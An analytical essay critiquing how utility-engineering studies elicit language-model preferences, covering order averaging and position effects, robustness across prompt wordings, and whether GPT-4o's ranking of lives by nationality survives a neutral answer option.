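Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging in Appendix G of their February 2025 version, which became Appendix K in the NeurIPS version. In preliminary experiments, they found that some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", regardless of the options' order. This was rarer in larger models but did not disappear. On pairs where a model's pooled confidence was below 70%, its answers often favored one letter, and the same letter from pair to pair. GPT-4o favored "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B".

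Utility Engineering proposed that a model without a preference, which still has to answer, may use one letter as a placeholder in all such cases. Averaging over both orders then records a tie. The researchers fitted utility scales with and without the averaging. Across a wide range of models, averaging gave markedly better held-out accuracy, and they took this as strong evidence that choosing by position expresses indifference.

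*Utility Engineering* illustrates this with GPT-4o's choices between a car and three sums of money. Offered the car or $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it takes the money and at $1,000 it takes the car, again in both orders. Its answers evidently depend on what the options are, and it defaults to "A" only when their values are not too far apart.

The NeurIPS version adds that order effects alone do not make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling, and that the only thing that matters is whether accuracy is high after averaging.

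The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because averaging should help whatever caused the model to answer by position. When each pair is shown in only one order, an answer decided by position counts as a win for whichever option came first. These arbitrary wins make the scale harder to fit and, if the held-out answers also come from a single order, make those answers harder to predict. Averaging removes them whether the model was indifferent, had a weak preference that the position effect overrode, or could not compare the options.

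### A position effect added to a real preference

Suppose that a model has a real preference and that position adds something to it. Let g be the preference for x over y and b the pull of the first slot, both in logits, the units of the Bradley–Terry scale. Then

log-odds of choosing x = g + b when x comes first

log-odds of choosing x = g − b when x comes second

With a preference of 1 and a position effect of 3, the model chooses x with probability 0.98 when x comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, compared with 0.73 if there were no position effect. In the next table, the position effect stays at 3 and the preference varies. The last column shows the preference a researcher would infer from the pooled proportion.

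| Real preference | x first | x second | Pooled | Without position effect | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.72 |

Averaging ranks the two options correctly in every row, since the pooled proportion is always above one half and rises with the real preference. If the position effect is the same for all pairs, a single utility scale underlies the answers in both orders, so the coherence of the pooled answers is not spurious.

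Order averaging does distort the distances on the scale. A preference of 1 shrinks to a fifth, while a preference of 6 keeps about three fifths of its size. This uneven shrinkage makes options that are close together look closer to ties than they are. Shrinking every preference by the same proportion would be harmless, since the scale's units are arbitrary. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results depend on distances. For example, they test whether the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its prizes, and they use the utility gap between two outcomes to measure how severe a reversal of the preference between them would be.

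If the position effect varies from pair to pair, a scale fitted to the pooled proportions can even rank the options incorrectly. A preference of 2 with a position effect of 3 gives a pooled proportion of 0.63, which is lower than the 0.73 for a preference of 1 with no position effect.

A position effect of this kind would also reproduce the evidence in Appendix G. Suppose the preference is again 1 and the position effect 3, with ten answers per order. In a single order, the first option wins almost every time, whether or not it is the preferred one. When all 20 answers are pooled, the preferred option has the majority about 65% of the time, the two tie 30% of the time, and the other option leads only 5% of the time. Averaging makes the data much easier to predict with a utility scale, although the model was never indifferent.

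The lean toward one letter among low-confidence pairs fits equally well. With a position effect of 3, every pair with a preference below about 2.6 has a pooled confidence below 70%, and the model leans toward the first option in all of them. Without the position effect, a model with a preference of 2.6 would choose its preferred option 93% of the time.

The car example doesn't decide between the two accounts either. Suppose that the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fit to quantities of other goods, and that the model always gives the answer with the higher total of preference and position effect. GPT-4o's answers then require only that the position effect outweigh the preference at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. A car worth anything from about $1,730 to $5,480 to the model can meet these conditions. If the car is worth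 $5,000 to the model, the model clearly prefers it to $3,000, but answering "A" in both orders hides this.

Some evidence for a position effect beyond ties comes from choices between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. For open-weight models, they read the internal scores that a model computes for every possible answer before turning them into probabilities, so they could detect shifts too small to change the choice. Moving an option within the menu could change its score. Preference rankings stayed fairly stable, but the strength of the preferences did not, and this instability affected the choices only near indifference.

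An added position effect would produce this pattern. If position mattered only when the model was indifferent, it should not change the model's scores for pairs on which the model has a clear preference. But investments with two numerical attributes are very different from kayaks and asteroids, and Buchanan and Foster also found that an irrelevant third option could change the strength of preference between the other two. Their result makes an added position effect plausible in general, but it does not show that such an effect explains GPT-4o's answers about the car.

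### Options that the model cannot rank

A model might also answer "A" because it cannot weigh the two options against each other. Mazeika and colleagues note in their background discussion that an agent might not decide between every pair of outcomes, and so might have "preferential gaps". A forced choice cannot record such a gap. If the model responds to a gap by always picking the same letter, averaging over the two orders again produces a tie.

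Slightly improving one option can expose the difference. If the car and $3,000 are exactly equal in value, then $3,100 should beat the car, because it beats $3,000. Suppose instead that GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,000 to $6,000. It would surely still take $6,000 over $2,000. The car would then need the same utility as both sums, which is impossible because the two sums have different utilities.

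A Thurstone model with separate variances could still partly hide the problem. As in the earlier example of an option that changes places, it can give the car an intermediate mean and a large variance, so that the car roughly ties with every sum in the range. The fit would be worse at the edges of the range, because a large variance also pulls the car's comparisons with $1,000 and $10,000 toward one half, while GPT-4o's answers there are unanimous. The unrounded proportions would show this misfit, but rounded accuracy would hardly reflect it.

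The published example cannot show whether such a range exists, because it includes only three sums, each at least three times the one below. GPT-4o probably answers "A" over at least some range around $3,000, since it would be a coincidence for one of the three sums to fall exactly on the point of indifference unless the researchers looked for it. A narrow range would be only weak evidence against indifference, because a model may treat $3,000 and $3,050 as practically the same, as a person might. A range from $2,000 to $6,000 would be much harder to explain as indifference.

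A wide range would not establish incomparability, because an added position effect also produces a wide range. In the table above, whichever option is listed first wins the majority in both orders for every preference between −3 and 3.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The three accounts predict different answers when the sum of money rises in small steps.

| | Indifference | Added position effect | Incomparability |
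|---|---|---|---|
| Sums at which the model answers "A" in both orders | A narrow range | A range that widens with the position effect | A wide range |
| Effect of a slightly higher sum within the range | A clear preference for the money | Slightly higher log-odds for the money in both orders | None |
| Position effect outside the range | None | As large in log-odds as inside it | None |

The researchers could test the last row on answers they already have by looking at pairs with a pooled proportion of, say, 0.75. If position matters only for pairs the model cannot decide, the proportion should be about 0.75 in each order. With an added position effect of 3, it would be 1.00 in one order and 0.50 in the other. Ten answers per order are too few to settle this for a single pair, but they would be enough across hundreds of pairs.

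The second row needs finer measurements than ten answers per order. With a preference of 1 and a position effect of 3, when the order favours the model's preferred option, the model gives the same answer all ten times in 83% of sets. A small rise in the sum would then usually go undetected in that order. A researcher would need hundreds of answers per question or the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters.

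Another useful question offers the same outcome as both options. The model has no preference between identical outcomes, so if it picks the first option more or less than half the time, the difference is due to position alone. Comparing this effect with the position effect on pairs where the model has a clear preference would show whether position affects choices in general or only ties. Researchers can also allow "no preference" as an answer, which tests the indifference account more directly.

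### Estimating the position effect instead of averaging over it

Researchers who ask each question in both orders can estimate the position effect as another parameter alongside the utilities, instead of averaging the proportions. In the example with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, the log-odds are 4 and −2. Their average, 1, is the real preference, and half their difference, 3, is the position effect. Averaging the proportions reduced that preference to 0.20 in log-odds.

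This often fails for a single pair, because a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten has infinite estimated log-odds. The usual solution is to fit one position effect to all pairs at once. You can then also express the effect in the same units as the options, for example as the amount of money that would make up for being listed second.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used a model of this type to study how language models choose hotel rooms. They combined six features, such as a harbour view or access to the hotel club, with five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night to make 480 rooms, which they paired at random into 240 questions. The language model had to choose "Scenario A" or "Scenario B" for a user, at a temperature of zero, which removes most randomness from its answers. They then fitted a logit model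 with one coefficient for each feature, one for price, and a constant for scenario B. They repeated the experiment with the two rooms in each question swapped.

The constant measures the position effect. A negative value means that the language model tends to choose scenario A when the rooms are otherwise equally attractive. Dividing the constant by the price coefficient expresses the effect in money.

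| Model | Constant for B, original order | Constant for B, swapped order | Value of the favoured slot per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.98 | −1.93 | HK$960 and HK$660, for A |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −2.42 | −2.89 | HK$100 and HK$150, for A |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.83 | HK$20 and HK$130, for B |

Being listed first affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices more than a harbour view did. Its choices implied that the view was worth HK$511 in the original order and HK$193 in the swapped one. Gemini-3.1-Pro had larger position constants, but a modest discount could offset them because price had far more influence on its choices than on Llama's. A position effect in logits is therefore hard to judge without knowing how strongly the model responds to everything else.

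GPT-4o leaned slightly toward "B" in the hotel questions, but it leaned toward "A" on low-confidence pairs in Appendix G. The two studies used different prompts, and the position effect apparently changed with them. Researchers who want to correct for the effect have to estimate it separately for each prompt.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, so the researchers could not estimate its preferences. The model more likely failed to compare the rooms than had no preference between paying HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. Averaging over both orders would have recorded this failure as indifference.

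A single constant is enough only if position adds the same amount to every choice. If it does, the values of the room features should differ between the two orders only by sampling error. Llama's value for the harbour view fell by more than half after the swap, and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Sampling error may account for much of these changes, since each fit uses 240 answers and GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not significant in the original order. One could test this by fitting both orders together and checking whether the coefficients for the features change with the order. Reusens and colleagues instead average the values from the two orders when they summarize their results.

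They acknowledge that a lean toward the first option would violate their assumption that the errors are independent. The constant accounts for a lean that is equally strong in every question, but not for one that depends on the rooms, which is also the kind that can distort an order-averaged utility scale.

### Whether a single model can need a mixture

Economists who study people often use a mixed logit model, in which the coefficients vary from one chooser to another. Reusens and colleagues decided against it. They argue that all the answers in a fit come from one language model and each is a draw from the same distribution, so there is no variation in preferences between choosers for a mixture to describe.

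This argument is sound for answers to one prompt in one order, but it does not extend to answers pooled over several contexts, because a single model's coefficients may change with the context. The study's own checks suggest that how much they change depends on the model. The researchers rephrased the scenarios in three ways and used both orders of each. The estimated values were fairly stable for Gemini-3.1-Pro, less stable for GPT-4o, and least stable for Llama 3.3 70B, where some became negative.

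The valuation of a feature also depended on how the prompt described it. The original prompt explained that access to the hotel club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and Llama 3.3 70B valued it at HK$1,874. Without this explanation, the value fell to HK$864. Part of this drop may be reasonable, since the shorter description lists fewer benefits. Pooling results from the two prompts would hide the difference.

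In the answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected, a mixture over contexts could have only two components, one for each order of the options. They could test for it without asking new questions by fitting utilities separately to the answers from each order, with a constant for position in both fits, and comparing the two scales. If the scales agreed, position would have added the same amount throughout, and the pooled ranking would be sound even if the distances between utilities were not. If they disagreed, the pooled scale would be a compromise between two sets of preferences, even if it predicted held-out answers well.

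## Fitting each wording separately and comparing the scales

Researchers can check whether pooling would blend different rankings by fitting a separate scale to each wording and comparing the results. Different rankings would make the scales diverge, so if the scales nearly coincide, pooling only combines rankings that already agree. Mazeika and colleagues ran this comparison in Appendix C of the February 2025 version of their paper, and it is their strongest direct reply to the charge of spurious coherence.

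### The checks in Appendix C

The researchers put the same preference questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in five groups of variations.

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish |
| Syntax | Altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors |
| Question | Small rephrasings, such as "select" for "prefer" |
| Labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue and Alpha/Beta |
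| Preceding text | None, or a long software-engineering task |

They calculated each outcome's mean utility under each version, then computed the Pearson correlations between versions in the same group. They describe the correlations as high in all five groups for both models, but don't set a threshold for "high".

The language check is the most demanding. The researchers translated both the outcomes and the question, so Arabic and English prompts share almost no words, and the model presumably learned the two languages from writers with different opinions. If GPT-4o's scale depended on the prompt's wording, translation should have changed it.

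The software check used tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The model saw a log containing a bug report, some code and a proposed fix, and then a preference question. The check also tracked seven outcomes through ten points in a log. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are slopes per point, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. This drift is small, but it could reorder neighbouring outcomes.

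Random variation in the answers would lower the correlation between two scales even if the wording made no difference. When Mazeika and colleagues changed only the temperature, the fitted means correlated above 0.99. The model gave new answers at each temperature, so sampling noise can't have lowered the correlation much. If the scales from two wordings correlated at 0.95, with as many answers per fit, the drop below 1 would mostly reflect a real difference between the wordings.

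This baseline matters more in studies with fewer answers. Suppose two fits to the same wording correlate at only 0.92, and fits to different wordings correlate at 0.90. Dividing 0.90 by 0.92 gives an estimated correlation without noise of 0.98, so the wording would hardly matter.

### What different rankings would look like

In the earlier example of two opposite rankings, the pooled table looked exactly like one ranking with errors. Fitting each wording separately would distinguish the two cases, because opposite rankings would produce scales with a correlation of −1.

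Mazeika and colleagues compared their scales with random utilities drawn from a normal distribution between −3 and 3. With 500 outcomes, a random set would usually correlate with a real scale at between −0.09 and 0.09. This confirms that a high correlation is not automatic, but exceeding that range shows little, because any two scales that put curing a disease above an asteroid impact would probably do so.

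The paper's simulated politicians provide a better comparison. The researchers began the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted a scale to each politician's answers. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The method can therefore detect different rankings within one language model when the prompt produces them. Averaging the Sanders and Trump scales with equal weight would give a scale that correlates at 0.75 with each, so a blend of two nearly unrelated rankings can still somewhat resemble both.

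The correlations between simulated politicians may make the checks in Appendix C look more sensitive than they are. The paper's political analysis used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the politicians and 150 US policy proposals as the outcomes. If the correlations come from that analysis, they concern a different model and a set of outcomes on which Sanders and Trump were bound to disagree. On the general list of outcomes, both would presumably rank falling poverty above a devastating asteroid, so their scales would look more alike.

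A correlation between scales also doesn't measure how well each scale fits its own answers. In the earlier example with five options and three contexts, every context contains a cycle, but the options' Borda scores still correlate at 0.63 to 0.75 between contexts. The main results of *Utility Engineering* show a good fit for the default English prompt after order averaging, but for the other versions, Appendix C compares only the utilities.

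### How many pairs a high correlation leaves reversed

Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If the utilities on two scales follow a bivariate normal distribution with Pearson correlation ρ, then

tau = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

share of pairs reversed = (1 − tau)/2 = arccos(ρ)/π

At a correlation of 0.95, tau is 0.80 and the two scales order 10% of pairs differently. With 500 outcomes, that is about 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs. The same distribution gives the chance that the second scale reverses the order of two outcomes, given their distance apart on the first scale in standard deviations of utility.

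| Correlation | All pairs reversed | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6% | 36% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 41% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 44% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.13 | 46% | 50% | 48% | 46% |

The reversals are concentrated among close pairs. At a correlation of 0.95, two wordings almost always put distant outcomes in the same order, but the order of a close pair under one wording is a poor predictor of its order under the other. Pooling does little harm in this case, because if seven scales all correlate with each other at 0.95, their average correlates with each of them at about 0.98.

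Real utilities need not be normally distributed, and the correlation between two scales can be high even when a few outcomes move a lot. If one outcome falls from first place to last in a list of 500 and the rest keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.99. A shift like the one in Claude's ranking of AI self-modification would hardly show up in a heatmap of correlations.

Large differences between categories can also keep the correlation high. Suppose that 90% of the variance in utility lies between categories, such as disasters and small gifts, and that two wordings agree completely on the category averages. The overall correlation is then 0.90 even if the rankings within categories are unrelated, and 0.95 if the correlation within categories is 0.5.

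Exchange rates are even more sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b. If a change of wording raises the utility of one good by δ, the number of units of another good needed to match it is multiplied by e^(δ/a), where a is the slope for that other good. With a slope of 0.3, a shift of 0.2 almost doubles the exchange rate. Yet if the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the new wording shifts each one by a random amount of about 0.2, the scales fitted to the two wordings still correlate at 0.98. High correlations are therefore much better evidence about the broad order of outcomes than about how many units of one good a model would trade for another.

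### What stayed fixed in every fit

The separate scales in Appendix C still average over the two orders of the options. If the position effect shrinks small preferences in the same way under every wording, the correlations between the scales stay high despite the distortion. The checks therefore cannot show whether ties between close options reflect indifference.

Position effects seem to depend partly on the prompt's wording, rather than varying unpredictably between questions. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured models' choices among numbers, names and cities under 50 prompts. A prompt that made models favor the first option for names was likely to do the same for cities.

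Most of the variations are also shallow. A typing error or a different pair of labels gives a model no reason to weigh outcomes differently. Trhlik and colleagues make a similar objection to the software logs, which are long but unrelated to the preference question. This limits what the checks can establish about a model's values in general, but it doesn't weaken them as a test of what most studies do, which is pool over labels and small rephrasings.

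Finally, the checks cover only two closely related OpenAI models from 2024. The main study found coherence in many models, and the correlation between wordings may be lower in the others than in GPT-4o.

### Rewordings in newer studies

Later work mostly supports the finding that small rewordings have modest effects, although few researchers fit a full utility scale to each wording. Trhlik and colleagues found three significant shifts between paraphrases in their country rankings, and chance alone would produce one or two at a 5% significance threshold. Changing the temperature produced 8 significant shifts in 150 comparisons, about the number expected by chance.

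How much the wording matters depends on what the model is comparing. *Bouba Beats Kiki* computed, for each of its 50 prompts, how often items with a certain feature beat items without it. For most preferences, this rate varied more across prompts when the items were numbers than when they were names or cities, possibly because a model has little basis for liking one number more than another, so the wording can influence its choice more.

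The effect of wording also depends on the kind of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models rewrite the prompts for its tests of values. The wording moderately affected the values that models reported in a questionnaire, but their decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable. The paper measured stability as the standard deviation across wordings divided by the mean, which can stay small even when two values with similar scores swap ranks.

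*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five templates that differed in framing, labels or option order. Two rephrasings gave broadly similar results to the original template, while option order affected the answers of every instruction-tuned model tested. If this holds more widely, the order averaging that Appendix C left in place is the greater risk.

### Separate scales for tasks and personas

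Larger changes of context produce larger differences. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a Thurstone scale to each of five framings in five models, using all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes and ten answers for each order of the two options. The rankings from different framings had an average Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.96. Under the bivariate normal assumption, about 9% of pairs would then change order between two framings.

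Outcomes moved by an average of only 2.5 places between two framings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of framings, and the rankings agreed less within some categories than over the whole list.

| Category | Average correlation between framings | Least similar pair of framings |
|---|---|---|
| AI agency | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
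| The model's own fate | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |

These figures are averages over the five models. For Qwen3-30B, the lowest correlation for human life was 0.42, which corresponds to about a third of the pairs being reversed. A pooled scale would preserve the broad order of categories but lose much of the detail about whose lives the model ranks higher, and researchers often report that detail.

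The ratios between utilities changed more than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the typical difference between two framings was a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero, so a ratio becomes very unstable when the outcome in its denominator has a utility near zero. When they used $1 million or $100 million as the denominator instead, the value of human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9 at the median.

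These shifts may not be changes in preference. A model that chooses an outcome for a Reddit post may be predicting what would suit Reddit, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the framing changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. The same ambiguity applies to personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate Thurstone scales to six personas and the default assistant over 6,000 tasks, and each persona's most and least preferred tasks matched its description. These scales presumably reflect the instructions at least as much as any preference of the underlying model.

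Instructions about the goal of a task can have a similar effect. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-5, choose 20 story features from a list of 200. Across all instructions, the models chose style features 1.78 times as often as plot features, and character features about as often as plot features. Compared with the basic instruction, an instruction to be creative left the share of style unchanged but cut plot by 19% and character by 29%. Character and plot were therefore roughly level under the basic instruction, but character fell about 12% behind under the creative one. The pooled result shows the models' stable preference for style but hides the change between plot and character.

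The bare question is itself a framing. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, it produced the second most divergent utility rankings, after the Reddit post. The wordings in Appendix C were many small variations on the bare question, so the scales fitted to them could agree closely and still not represent how the model ranks outcomes while it works on a task.

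## Adding a neutral answer: the value of lives by nationality in GPT-4o

The prompts compared so far vary in order, wording or task, but nearly all of them make the model pick one of two options. Forcing a choice matters most for questions that many people would refuse to answer that way. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's forced choices that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. The prompts did not let GPT-4o answer that the lives were worth the same.

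Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They tested this by adding one, in a case study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, their paper on survey measurements of language models' cultural values.

### The same countries with and without a midpoint

The case study used the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment. Each question asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving the life of a person from one country (option A) and saving the life of a person from another (option B). On the 5-point scale, 1 meant a strong preference for A, 3 meant "No preference", and 5 meant a strong preference for B. The 4-point scale had no neutral option.

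Khan and colleagues asked about all 55 pairs of countries in both directions, three times each, at a temperature of 1.0, which gave 330 answers per scale. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each country.

On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the 4-point scale, the countries' scores formed a hierarchy.

A constant position effect cannot explain the hierarchy, because it would have put every score at 0.50. Chance could explain a small part of it. Each score averages 60 ratings, and a model that picked at random between the two middle answers, with equal odds, would typically spread the 11 countries over a range of about 0.07. Much larger differences mean that the answers depended on the countries.

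The paper also tested the effect of format in a separate experiment, in which five models answered 180 opinion questions. The answer options were in ascending or descending order, and the models replied with either a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers. The nationality test is partly protected from such shifts, because a tendency to give low numbers favors option A, and swapping the countries cancels that effect.

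### Two measures of indifference

When a model must choose one of two options, researchers infer indifference from a pooled proportion of one half. Adding a midpoint lets the model choose "No preference" directly. If a model always picks the same letter when it is indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues propose, every pair that gets "No preference" should come out as a tie in the forced choice, but the two measures disagree for GPT-4o.

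The forced-choice ranking can still be coherent, because GPT-4o may follow one consistent scale when it has to choose and value all countries equally when it can answer neutrally. But pooling the two formats would hide this difference. Suppose GPT-4o chooses one country over another in 70% of forced choices and answers "No preference" whenever it can. If each neutral answer counts as half a win for both sides, as in Cattelan's student data, and both formats have equal weight, the pooled proportion is 0.60. Every other proportion also moves halfway toward 0.50. The Borda scores keep their order, so the pooled ranking is the same as the forced-choice ranking, even though that ranking appears in only one of the two formats.

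A pooled proportion of one half is ambiguous too. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 20 answers per dilemma in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which averages to exactly 0.50. Through Anthropic's command-line client, its majority letter was the same in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, compared with about a third expected from random answers. Through the programming interface with reasoning on, the count was four. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the count fell from all 18 to four, and its answers changed from near ties to fairly decisive choices.

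Won and colleagues do not regard the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values, since reasoning might create a preference as well as reveal one. But the ties clearly depended on how the researchers questioned the model, so an averaged tie is a poor standard for judging whether a reported "No preference" is accurate.

### From a small leaning to a large exchange rate

Averaging over order can reveal leanings that barely show in the individual answers. Suppose a model answers "A" ten times out of ten when Japan is option A, and nine times out of ten when the United States is option A. Pooled over both orders, it chooses Japan 55% of the time. Nineteen of the 20 answers fit a habit of answering "A", yet a utility scale fitted to many such pairs would rank the countries.

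The resulting exchange rates can be large because they compare the effect of nationality with the effect of the number of people saved. A rate of ten American lives per Japanese life means that changing the nationality shifts the utility as much as a tenfold change in the number saved. The rate does not measure how strongly either one affects the model's choices.

Suppose a model chooses lives in one country over an equal number in another in 60% of pooled answers. If all variances are equal and utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the exchange rate between the two countries' lives depends on how often the model chooses ten lives over one from the same country.

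| Ten lives chosen over one | Exchange rate between the countries |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10 to 1 |
| 75% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.3 to 1 |

An exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life can therefore arise when GPT-4o picks the Japanese life over the American one just 60% of the time, but only if it also picks ten lives over one about 60% of the time. If it picks ten lives over one 99% of the time, the same rate requires it to pick the Japanese life over the American one 99% of the time as well. That would be a strong preference, and its disappearance on the 5-point scale would need another explanation.

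### A report of near ties or a trained norm

The two scales are hard to reconcile by supposing that "No preference" covers all pairs that are close to a tie. On that account, GPT-4o forms a slightly noisy preference at each question and reports it only if it falls outside a neutral band. All 330 answers were neutral. If they are treated as independent, the rate of other answers is probably below 0.9%, so the band would have to extend at least 2.6 standard deviations of the noise to either side of a tie. A preference at the edge of a band that wide would win 99.5% of forced choices, so it would not be close to a tie.

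Unless answers are much less noisy on the 5-point scale, GPT-4o thus answers "No preference" in far more cases than near ties. It seems to follow a rule for questions of this type. Developers fine-tune chat models on human approval, and most raters would presumably object to any other answer about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this, writing that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked outright, even though its choices imply one. On this view, GPT-4o still has the leaning but has been trained to give the neutral answer.

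Research on social bias gives this view some support. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions that compare social groups. When models still gave a definite answer, their preferences closely matched those in the forced-choice version. A model's abstention rate was a poor indicator of how unequally it treated the groups. The same comparison can't be made for GPT-4o, because it gave no definite answers once the neutral option was available.

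A model can also lean strongly towards one answer when forced to choose, yet switch completely to a neutral answer when one is available. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked models to attribute phrases to a girl, a boy or a non-binary person, although the phrases contained no gender cue. The open model clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time. When it could answer "can't tell", it did so for every phrase. The neutral answer was correct here, and the 85% was a default that appeared only when the model had to guess. GPT-4o's ranking of countries could be the same kind of default. If so, calling it a value would be misleading, even if the ranking is perfectly consistent.

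The same paper shows that some biases persist when models can give equal answers. Its six models could rate violence against men and women as equally acceptable, but in all 120 combinations of model, act and stakes, they rated violence for a greater good as more acceptable, on average, against men. Asking GPT-4o to rate saving a life in each country in a separate question would be a comparable test for nationality, because no question would prompt it to state that all lives are equal.

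Language models do not always choose a neutral option when they can. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could flip a coin to decide which patient should receive a kidney, but they did so very rarely, and less often than people. So the uniform answers about nationality probably depend partly on the subject, not just on the presence of a neutral option.

The case study puts one life on each side, so valuing all lives equally and following a rule against ranking nationalities lead to the same answer. Offering unequal numbers of lives would help separate the explanations. Suppose GPT-4o can save five Americans, save one Japanese person, or answer "No preference". If it values all lives equally, it should save the five. If it trades ten American lives for one Japanese life, it should save the one. If it follows a rule against ranking nationalities, it may again answer "No preference".

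### Replies to the neutral-option test

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings rather than fitting exchange rates as Mazeika and colleagues did. The 4-point hierarchy therefore reproduces the finding that GPT-4o treats nationalities unequally under forced choice, but not the ten-to-one exchange rate. This difference in method does not explain away the neutral answers, because if one scale governed GPT-4o's answers in both formats, equal ratings for single lives would imply an exchange rate of one at that quantity.

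In online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, its authors defended forced choice as common practice in behavioural economics. They argued that indifferent people also have to pick something, and that averaging over both orders turns their picks into ties. This is a good answer to the worry that forced choice invents preferences, but it does not address a leaning that survives the averaging and disappears once the model can decline to choose.

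Forcing a choice also makes people reveal which way they lean when they might otherwise use a midpoint to avoid a difficult or embarrassing question. The same reasoning applies to a language model if its neutral answer is a trained norm. Mazeika also doubted that models would reliably report indifference, having seen a few cases where a model that split its answers evenly between two options still gave reasons for whichever one it had just picked.

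Mazeika made a larger concession in the same discussion by saying that models do not have a single utility function. Letting them reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one. Mazeika compared this to the difference between fast, intuitive judgments and slow, deliberate ones in people, and argued that both kinds of values are meaningful. But reasoning does not always push answers toward equality. In the dilemmas that Won and colleagues used, it led models to choose one option where they had otherwise answered with a tie.

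The exchange rates also shrank when a participant in the discussion reran the experiment with prompts stating that the group not saved would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Nigeria still ranked above Japan and Japan above the United States, so the new wording changed the size of the gaps more than the ranking. Mazeika replied that the original and new prompts describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match.

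That is a fair defence of each scale taken separately. But it also means that "the value of a life" in these results is specific to one way of asking the question, and that an average over several ways would depend on how many of them mention the deaths, allow reasoning or include a midpoint.

### Tests on 2026 models

Recent work on nationality has largely kept the forced choice. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries using thousands of such choices from models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It measures which countries a model favours, not how the model values lives. Trhlik and colleagues compared lives across seven world regions, also without offering a neutral answer. Neither project can show whether the rankings would hold if models could answer neutrally.

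*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted GPT-5.4 mini's utilities for saving people from different countries. The three highest-ranked outcomes were saving 60 people from Kenya, 60 from Ethiopia and 60 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the lowest was saving one person from Saudi Arabia. The top and bottom outcomes differ in both nationality and the number of people saved.

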